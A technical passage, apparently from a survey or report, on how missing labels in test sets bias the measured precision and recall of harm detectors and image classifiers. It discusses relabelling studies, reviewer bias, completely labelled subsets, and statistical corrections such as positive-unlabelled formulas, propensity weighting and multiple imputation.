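ImageNet-1k gives each photograph one of 1,000 labels, such as "sunglasses" or "suspension bridge", although many photographs show several of these things. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) re-annotated 31,250 of its validation images, covering 625 of the categories. Trained annotators marked every ImageNet object in each image, or noted that there was none. Because they could not remember all 1,000 categories, they saw a model's top 20 predictions for each image. Kisel and colleagues accept that this could bias the labels but found that it prevented many omissions.

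| Result of the re-annotation | Share of images |
|---|---|
| The old label is correct and no other applies | 51.8% |
| The old label is correct but others are missing | 34.4% |
| The old label is wrong and one other applies | 6.1% |
| The old label is wrong and several others apply | 3.5% |
| No ImageNet label applies | 4.3% |

Missing labels are therefore much more common than wrong ones. Kisel and colleagues measured the effect on 13 models, each of which gave one answer per image and got credit for matching any of the new labels. The accuracy of PaliGemma 2, a general-purpose model from Google, rose from 37.1 to 47.9 per cent, and that of GPT-4o from 76.4 to 82.4. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 90 per cent. (Part of each model's new score is automatic, because any answer counted as correct for the 4.3 per cent of images without a valid label.)

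The ranking changed less than in MS MARCO. The top two models and the bottom five kept their places, and only the models between them moved. But on the images where the old label was wrong and one other label applied, EVA-02 came twelfth, while first place went to InternVL3.5, a general-purpose model that ranked eleventh overall. EVA-02 had probably learned some of ImageNet's labelling mistakes.

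The scoring rule may explain part of the difference from MS MARCO. A model that names only one object per image can't lose points for naming a second, so this test doesn't show how missing labels affect the scores of models that report everything they find.

### The advantage of being reviewed

Reviewing disputed detections favours the detectors whose output is reviewed. Suppose a second detector, like the first in the 1,000-post example, finds 96 of the recorded threats and 64 of the 80 unrecorded ones, with 20 false alarms, but its 64 include the 16 that the first detector missed. If the developer adds only the threats confirmed among the first detector's reports, 160 of the first detector's hits count as correct, but only 144 of the second's do. The first gets an F1 of 0.88 and the second 0.79, although both have a true F1 of 0.84.

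Weber and colleagues ran into this problem when they corrected HOCON34k. They ran GPT-4o on all the test comments, and it disagreed with the label on 313 of them. Three annotators rechecked those 313 without seeing the old labels, and their majority vote changed 201 labels, 137 of them from "not hate speech" to "hate speech". Every change turned an answer that had counted as a GPT-4o error into a correct one. The annotators never saw the comments that GPT-4o and the old label both got wrong. Weber and colleagues warn that this selection may favour GPT-4o.

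On the corrected labels, GPT-4o with one example in its prompt had a recall of 0.95, up from 0.77. It overtook a classifier trained on HOCON34k, whose recall hardly changed from 0.85. The new labels explain only part of GPT-4o's rise, because Weber and colleagues also ran the models again, and their published scores imply that GPT-4o flagged about 660 comments the second time, up from about 540. OpenAI's moderation service shows the effect of the labels more clearly, because it flagged between 613 and 623 comments in every run. Its precision rose from 0.38 to 0.49 and its recall from 0.70 to 0.77.

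Kisel and colleagues had the 2,972 images whose old label was wrong annotated a second time. Annotators saw four anonymous suggestions in random order: the old label, the first-round labels, and the answers of GPT-4o and one other model. After this round, GPT-4o's measured accuracy on these images rose from 34 to 55 per cent. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with the first-round labels, annotators adopted its answer or added it to theirs about half the time.

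This could be because the first-round annotators made many mistakes on these difficult images, as Kisel and colleagues conclude, or because seeing a plausible suggestion made the second-round annotators more willing to accept it. Having a comparison group annotate the images again without suggestions could have distinguished between these explanations. Anonymity prevents annotators from deferring to a particular source, but it can't stop them from accepting an answer they would not have thought of.

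The fairest remedy is to review the disputed detections of every detector in the comparison, as Arabzadeh and colleagues did by pooling the top results of eleven systems. One system gained from the new labels, so they checked whether this was because its own results were in the pool. It still gained when they rebuilt the labels without the passages it had contributed. A developer can run the same check on each detector. If a detector's rank drops when its own contributions are left out, the labels are still too incomplete to compare it with detectors whose disputed detections nobody has reviewed.

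New detectors will always be at a disadvantage against those whose reports have already been reviewed, so pooling must continue as new detectors appear. Arabzadeh and colleagues propose that whenever a new system ranks an unjudged passage first, people should compare that passage with the best known answer. The equivalent for harm detection is to review a new detector's unjudged reports before publishing its score.

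### Language models as reviewers

Recent evidence suggests that language models would uphold too many disputed detections, although they could review every one at little cost. Fernandes and colleagues had four experts grade 812 pairs of a query and a legal document as irrelevant (0), partially relevant (1) or relevant (2). Three language models, each used with two different prompts, graded the same pairs and consistently gave higher grades than the experts. The average size of the difference was between 0.46 and 0.66 points, and kappa, a measure of agreement, was between 0.32 and 0.53.

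Fernandes and colleagues ranked 15 search systems, first with the experts' grades and then with the models'. On measures that reward a system for putting relevant documents near the top, the two rankings were often nearly the same, with a Kendall's tau above 0.90. The models' rankings were sometimes closer to the experts' combined ranking than a single expert's ranking was. The models' grades were less reliable for precision and recall over the top ten results, and Fernandes and colleagues advise against using them for these measures. Detector scores are mostly built from precision and recall, so the same problem may affect harm detection, although judging relevance to a legal query is different from judging whether a threat is present.

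A lenient reviewer helps weak detectors most. Suppose a language model accepts every real threat and half of the false alarms. The first detector in the example, with 160 hits and 20 false alarms, would get a precision of 0.94 instead of 0.89. A detector with the same hits and 60 false alarms would get 0.86 instead of 0.73. The gap in precision between them would halve.

In the HOCON34k review of disputed comments, GPT-4o agreed with the four reviewers on all 51 comments about which they were unanimous. It disagreed with the old label on 313 comments, and the three annotators sided with it in 64 per cent of those cases. If Weber and colleagues had let GPT-4o change the labels on its own, they would have made 112 changes that a majority of the annotators rejected.

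A language model is more useful for choosing which posts people should read than for deciding whether the label or the detector is right. In the HOCON34k review, using one cut the reading from 1,592 comments to 313. To find errors that the model shares with the old labels, people also have to read a random sample of the posts where the two agree. The model should not be one of the detectors under test, or closely related to one, because it would tend to confirm its own mistakes.

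### A completely labelled subset

A developer can have annotators check some of the posts for every category instead of reviewing detections. In this completely labelled subset, an unmarked category means someone looked for the harm and did not find it. The labels don't depend on any detector's output, so the subset is equally fair to all detectors, including future ones.

Annotators should answer a separate yes/no question for each category, because people mark fewer harms on a select-all form and can miss obvious ones, as Kou and colleagues' annotators did. Two annotators should label each post independently, as in a review of detections.

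The form also needs an explicit "can't tell" option. Byun and colleagues told annotators to leave a category unmarked when they were unsure, which keeps out doubtful labels but makes "unsure" look the same as "absent". Weber and colleagues let reviewers mark a comment as lacking context. Ferrao and colleagues let annotators flag a prompt for removal, and these flags were the main reason 11 per cent of their annotations were dropped. If the dataset records such answers as unknown, a researcher can mask them or calculate bounds.

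The posts should be a random sample of the whole test set. A sample of posts that a detector flagged, or that two models disagreed about, would contain too many hard cases, as in the WildGuardMix relabelling. But 200 random posts will contain only about two examples of a harm that occurs in 1 per cent of posts. To get more examples, a developer can add posts that have the rare label or that any of several detectors flagged, provided that the dataset records each post's chance of selection. A post five times as likely to be chosen then counts a fifth as much in the score.

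A random sample of 200 of the 1,000 posts would contain about 40 threats. The detector would make about 36 reports in this sample, correctly identifying about 32 of the threats and making about 4 false reports. The table compares this subset with the review of 49 disputed detections.

| | Review of 49 detections | Complete labels for 200 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.91) | 0.89 (0.75 to 0.96) |
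| Recall | No valid estimate | 0.80 (0.65 to 0.90) |
| Covers other categories | No | Yes |
| Can score a new detector | Only after another review | Yes |

Reviewing disputed detections gives a much more exact estimate of precision for less reading, because reviewers read only the posts in doubt. A completely labelled subset is better for a team that compares many detectors or needs to know what they miss. A team can also combine the two methods, using the subset to measure recall and reviewing extra detections to measure precision.

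Labelling a post for all fourteen categories takes less than fourteen times as long as giving it one label, because the annotator reads the post only once. If reading takes 20 seconds and each answer takes 5, a post takes 25 seconds with one label and 90 seconds with fourteen answers, or 3.6 times as long. For comparison, Ferrao and colleagues' annotators took a median of 57 seconds to describe the intent behind a difficult prompt in a sentence and rate its harm. At 90 seconds per post, two annotators would each need 5 hours to label the 200 posts completely, or 25 hours to label all 1,000. In the same 25 hours, they could both give a single label to 3,600 posts, but second harms would still go unrecorded.

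## Estimating true precision and recall from incomplete labels

A developer who can't afford to label every post for every category can still try to calculate what a detector's scores would have been with complete labels. This requires the existing labels and an estimate of how many harms the annotators left out and of which kinds.

Most of the methods come from research on positive-unlabelled data, in which some items are known positives and the rest are a mix of positives and negatives. In the 1,000-post example, the 120 posts labelled as threats are the known positives. The other 880 include 80 threats and 800 non-threats, and the labels don't show which are which.

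### Correcting with the true share of threats

Jain and colleagues derive a formula for precision that needs one outside number, α, the share of posts that really contain the harm:

precision = α × recall / share of posts reported

The numerator, α times recall, is the share of all posts that the detector correctly reports. In the example, α is 0.2 and the detector reports 180 of the 1,000 posts. If annotators recorded threats at random, the measured recall of 0.80 can be used as true recall. Precision is then 0.2 × 0.80 / 0.18 = 0.889, which is correct. Dividing measured precision by the labelling rate e gives the same answer, 0.533 / 0.6 = 0.889, because either α or e can be calculated from the other once the number of labels is known.

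This correction also restores rankings that random omissions have reversed. Detector X had a measured F1 score of 0.600 and detector Y had 0.622, but dividing each detector's precision by 0.6 and recomputing F1 gives the true scores of 0.818 for X and 0.800 for Y.

The value of α and the share of posts reported must describe the same posts. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, separate two situations that researchers often confuse. The unlabelled items can be a fresh random sample, or they can be what remains of a single collection after annotators have labelled some of the positives. Harm datasets are usually of the second kind, and the remainder contains fewer positives than the whole:

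share of positives among unlabelled posts = (1 − e)α / (1 − eα)

Here that is 0.08 / 0.88, or 9 per cent. A developer who combined an α of 0.2 with the 84 reports among the 880 unlabelled posts would get an impossible precision of 1.68.

Jain and colleagues extend their method to labels that are sometimes wrong. Let β be the share of posts labelled as threats that really are threats. Then

recall = ((1 − α) × measured recall − (1 − β) × share of posts reported) / (β − α)

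Suppose 12 of the 120 labelled posts are not threats, so β is 0.9, and the detector reports 87 of the 120. Measured recall is 0.725, and the first formula gives a precision of 0.81. The extended formula gives a recall of 0.80, and therefore a precision of 0.89, but it assumes that the 12 mislabelled posts are typical harmless posts. If they are furious insults that the detector also mistakes for threats, it reports about 98 of the 120, and the corrected precision is 1.01.

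In tests on twelve datasets with known labels, Jain and colleagues hid positives at random, then tried to recover the true scores. Corrections based on the real α and β worked well on the whole. Corrections based on software estimates of α and β did about as well on average, but they could also make a score less accurate. On a set of bank records with no wrong labels, the true ROC area was 0.884 and the uncorrected one was 0.842. Correcting it with estimated values more than doubled the error, from 0.04 to between 0.09 and 0.12. Jain and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing the corrected score next to the uncorrected one.

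### Why each detector needs its own correction

If annotators favour salient threats, measured precision in the example is 0.60, and dividing it by e gives exactly 1. The developer would conclude that the detector raised no false alarms, although it raised 20. Dividing instead by e_D, the labelling rate among the threats this detector found (108/160 = 0.675), gives the true precision of 0.889. Multiplying the measured recall of 0.90 by e/e_D gives the true recall of 0.80.

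A second detector run on the same posts needs a different divisor. Suppose 100 of the 200 threats are blatant and 100 are veiled, and annotators recorded 90 per cent of the blatant ones and 30 per cent of the veiled ones. That makes 120 labels, as before. The second detector is better than the first at finding veiled threats but worse at finding blatant ones.

| | First detector | Second detector |
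|---|---|---|
| Blatant threats found | 100 | 60 |
| Veiled threats found | 60 | 100 |
| False alarms | 20 | 20 |
| Reports confirmed by the labels | 108 | 84 |
| Measured precision | 0.600 | 0.467 |
| Measured precision / e | 1.000 | 0.778 |
| e_D | 0.675 | 0.525 |
| Measured precision / e_D | 0.889 | 0.889 |

The two detectors are equally precise, but dividing both measured precisions by e still makes the first look much more precise. A single detector's e_D also changes with its threshold. If a higher threshold left the first detector flagging only the blatant threats, its e_D would rise to 0.9.

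Software that estimates e from the labels alone can't solve this, because it has to make a further assumption. As Bekker and colleagues explain, one option is to assume that certain kinds of posts are always positive. The share of those posts with a label then estimates e. This works if annotators record every kind of threat equally often. In the table's example, the software would rely on the blatant threats, because they are the most obvious, and would put e near 0.9 when it is 0.6.

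### Weighting each label by its chance of being recorded

A developer who knew the two recording rates would not need e_D. If annotators record 30 per cent of veiled threats and 90 per cent of blatant ones, each recorded veiled threat stands for 1/0.3, or about 3.3, veiled threats, and each recorded blatant threat stands for 1/0.9, or about 1.1, blatant threats. This is called inverse-propensity weighting, where an item's propensity is its chance of getting a label.

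For the first detector, the labels confirm 90 blatant threats and 18 veiled ones, so the estimated number of correct reports is 90/0.9 + 18/0.3 = 160. For the second, it is 54/0.9 + 30/0.3 = 160. Both therefore have a precision of 160/180. The same weights apply to every detector and give an estimated total of 200 threats, so each detector has a recall of 160/200 = 0.80.

Researchers who tag documents from lists of many thousands of tags use a version called propensity-scored precision. For each document, they take the system's k highest-ranked tags, add 1/p for each one that the labels confirm, where p is that tag's propensity, and divide the sum by k. If annotators record a tag half the time it applies, a correct prediction counts as 2 when the label is there and 0 when it isn't, so it counts as 1 on average.

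The hard part is finding p. Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues (2022) criticise the standard method in *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification*. That method, a formula known as JPV, calculates a tag's propensity from how often the tag appears. Its two constants come from one Wikipedia dataset and one Amazon dataset, and researchers routinely apply the average of those values to other datasets. When real systems were scored this way, precision for the top-ranked tag came to an impossible 197 per cent on one dataset and 326 per cent on another. Published figures don't show this because researchers divide the scores by the highest score that any system could get.

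With the usual constants, JPV gives threats a propensity of 0.59 in the 1,000-post example, which happens to be nearly right. Copying every post ten times would raise this estimate to 0.78, although the annotators' behaviour would be the same. There is also no reason a harm's frequency should determine how often annotators notice it.

A single propensity per category is also too simple. Schultheis and colleagues point out that annotators are unlikely to forget the tag "Italy" on an article with "Italy" in its title, but may well forget it on other articles about the country. Similarly, annotators are less likely to miss a threat that contains the word "kill" than one that doesn't.

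On a one-answer form, the propensity depends on which other harms are in the post, and the labels don't record those harms. In the example with harms A and B, annotators recorded B every time it appeared alone but only 30 per cent of the time when A was also present. A post labelled B should count once in the first case and 3.3 times in the second, but the label is the same in both. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* notes that modelling becomes impossible when recording depends on something the data do not contain. A developer could try to predict from the text whether A is present, but that requires a reliable detector for A, and testing that detector runs into the same problem of incomplete labels.

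### How small chances make the estimate unstable

Suppose a detector correctly reports 100 threats, and each has the same chance of having a label. The developer can estimate this total by counting the labelled threats and dividing by that chance. The estimate is right on average, but it varies with how many of the threats get labels.

| Chance of a label | Labelled threats expected | Range of 95 per cent of estimates |
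|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 93 to 107 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 84 to 116 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 70 to 130 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 41 to 159 |

Schultheis and Babbar show that for small propensities the variance grows in proportion to 1/p. They also prove that, if labels go missing independently, there is essentially no other estimator that is right on average, so a different formula can't reduce the variance without introducing bias. Errors in the propensities also matter more when the propensities are small. Using 0.85 instead of 0.90 inflates the count by 6 per cent, while using 0.05 instead of 0.10 doubles it.

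Estimates of recall calculated post by post are worse still. Schultheis and Babbar give an example equivalent to a post that contains a threat and an insult, of which the detector reports only the threat. Each label has a one-in-three chance of being recorded. True recall is 0.5. Their estimator gives the post a score of 3 if only the threat is recorded, −1.5 if both are, and 0 otherwise. These scores average to 0.5, but none of them is close to it. In a simulation with 10,000 items, the estimate became too erratic to use when propensities fell below about 0.4, and ordinary uncorrected recall was closer to the truth.

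The post-by-post estimator also fails on single-label datasets, because it assumes that labels go missing independently. If annotators must choose one of the two harms and pick each half the time, the post scores 2 when they pick the threat and 0 when they pick the insult. The average is 1, twice the true recall. Propensity-scored precision avoids this problem because it adds up a separate contribution for each category.

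### Filling in the missing labels

Multiple imputation replaces each missing value with a plausible guess, calculates the result, and repeats this many times with different guesses. Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, apply it to missing test labels. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate, for each missing label, the probability that it is positive.
2. Draw a yes or no for each one at random, using those probabilities.
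3. Calculate precision, recall or another score as if the drawn labels were real.
4. Repeat, and keep all the scores.

Under certain conditions, the resulting distribution of scores is provably close to a bell curve for precision, recall and F1. A developer can therefore calculate its centre and width directly instead of using random draws.

In the example with random recording, the labels confirm 96 of the 180 reports, and 70 more are on posts labelled with another harm. Suppose a model gives each of the 70 a 90 per cent chance of being a threat, and the developer treats the 14 reports on benign posts as false alarms. The distribution of precision is then centred on 0.88, with 95 per cent of it between 0.86 and 0.91. This range is far narrower than the bounds of 0.533 and 0.922, but the extra certainty comes entirely from the model. If only 20 of the 70 were threats, precision would be 0.64,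 which is outside the range.

The probabilities must therefore be well calibrated, which means that about 90 per cent of the labels given a 90 per cent chance of being positive should be positive. Dervovic and Cashmore tested this on six datasets by hiding up to 30 per cent of the labels. The table shows the average error in each score when they hid 30 per cent at random.

| Treatment of the missing labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
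|---|---|---|---|
| Leave those items out | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Impute with calibrated probabilities | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Impute with a probability of one half | 0.045 | 0.103 | 0.092 |

Imputing with poor probabilities was much worse than leaving the items out. Dervovic and Cashmore then hid labels unevenly, so that from 10 to 90 per cent of the hidden labels were positive, and every method became less accurate. Imputation still generally did better than leaving items out, except for recall. When few of the hidden labels were positive, the calibrated probabilities were too high, so imputation added positives that did not exist and made the classifier seem to miss more positives than it did.

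Harm datasets are a harder case than any of these tests. A harmful post with only one of fourteen labels is missing 93 per cent of them. Imputation, like masking, needs a dataset that shows which labels are missing.

The fact that annotators left a harm unmarked is itself evidence, which the probabilities should take into account. If a post's text suggests a probability f that it contains a threat, and annotators would record such a threat with probability e, Bekker and colleagues give the probability for an unlabelled post as

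f(1 − e) / (1 − fe)

Suppose an item has a probability f = 0.7 of being a threat, and a threat has a probability e = 0.6 of being labeled. If the item is unlabeled, the probability that it is a threat falls to f(1 − e)/(1 − fe), or about 0.48. A developer who used 0.7 to impute the missing labels would add too many threats. But a model trained on the incomplete labels tends to underestimate f, so imputing with its estimates tends to add too few.

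### Estimating the rates from a completely labelled subset

All these methods need rates that can't be calculated from the published labels alone. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Extreme Classification With Missing Labels* (2020) treats a label as correct if the annotator would confirm it when asked. This definition suggests estimating the rates directly by asking annotators about every category on a sample of posts and comparing their answers with the original labels.

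In the random subset of 200 posts described earlier, the detector found 32 of the 40 threats. Suppose the original labels include 24 of the 40, and 22 of the 32. The subset then provides three estimates:

- α = 40/200 = 0.20
- e = 24/40 = 0.60
- e_D = 22/32 = 0.69

It can also be used to check whether annotators recorded threats at random. They had labelled 22 of the 32 threats that the detector found but only 2 of the 8 that it missed, which suggests that the annotators and the detector tend to find the same threats.

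Dividing the full test set's measured precision of 0.60 by the estimated e_D of 0.69 gives 0.87. But 32 threats are too few to estimate e_D precisely. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.51 to 0.82, so the corrected precision could be anything from 0.73 to 1. Counting correct reports in the subset gives a narrower interval, 0.75 to 0.96, so the correction has no advantage here.

A better approach is to use the subset only to estimate how many of the unconfirmed reports are real threats. If the recorded threats are right, the 108 confirmed reports need no estimate. The subset contains 14 of the detector's 72 unconfirmed reports, and 10 of those 14 are real threats. Applying that share to all 72 gives a precision of (108 + 72 × 10/14) / 180 = 0.89, with an interval of about 0.78 to 0.95. The gain is small but requires no further reading.

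Researchers who use language models as judges face the same calculation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the share of answers that a judge accepts, p, with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (p + specificity − 1) / (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

Sensitivity is the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and specificity is the chance that it rejects a wrong one. If the dataset's labels are the judge and a detector's reports are the answers, sensitivity is e_D. If no label is wrong, specificity is 1 and the formula reduces to measured precision divided by e_D.

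*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, and that developers can reuse a calibration for another model only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Labels that miss veiled threats more often than blatant ones don't meet that condition, because e_D changes with the detector.

To estimate an e_D of about 0.68 to within 0.05, a developer needs about 340 threats that the detector found. That takes about 2,100 random posts at the example's rates, or about 42,000 for a harm that occurs in 1 per cent of posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a cheaper way to estimate α, in which a model helps choose the sample and a language model labels it. The language model's errors then add to the uncertainty of the estimate.

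The uncertainty can be wide in practice. Singh and colleagues' estimate of the labelling rate on Bluesky ranges from about 0.11 to 0.41. A detector with a measured precision of 0.10 against Bluesky's labels would therefore have a corrected precision between 0.24 and 0.91, even assuming that e_D equals e.

### Reporting a range of scores

When e_D is uncertain, a developer can publish the score for every plausible value. The table shows these scores for the first detector, with 108 confirmed reports out of 180. Recall and F1 also depend on the total number of threats, assumed here to be 200.

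| Assumed e_D | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

If the recorded threats are correct, e_D must be at least 0.60, because a lower value would put precision above 1. The upper limit on e_D has to come from evidence such as a completely labelled subset. With the subset's upper limit of 0.82, the developer would report a precision between 0.73 and 1.

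Without a subset, the developer can start by assuming that harms are recorded at random, then allow larger and larger departures from that assumption. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) does this for missing survey-style outcomes. It uses a parameter for how badly an assumption fails, and proves that the range of possible answers never shrinks as the parameter grows. In the example, where e is 0.6, precision is between 0.91 and 1 if e_D is at most 10 per cent higher than e. If e_D is up to 50 per cent higher, precision could be as low as 0.67.

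A single number may be more useful than a table to a reader who wants to know whether a particular conclusion holds. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper written at Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) recommend publishing the break-even value, at which a finding would stop being true. They treat successful appeals as a minimum count of wrongful removals. In their example, a platform promises an error rate of no more than 3 per cent, removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36 per cent of the reversals were made for reasons other than a wrongful removal.

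The first detector's precision is at least 0.80 if e_D, the share of the threats it found that annotators recorded, is no more than 0.75. That condition is met if annotators recorded two in three of those threats, but not if they recorded nine in ten.

Comparisons between detectors have a break-even value too. The first detector's measured precision is 0.600 and the second's is 0.467, so the first is more precise only if the second's e_D is more than 78 per cent of the first's. The true values of e_D are 0.675 for the first and 0.525 for the second, a ratio of 78 per cent, so the two detectors are equally precise. A leaderboard would still show a gap of 0.13 between them, which a developer would have good reason to doubt if they knew that the second was built to catch veiled threats.
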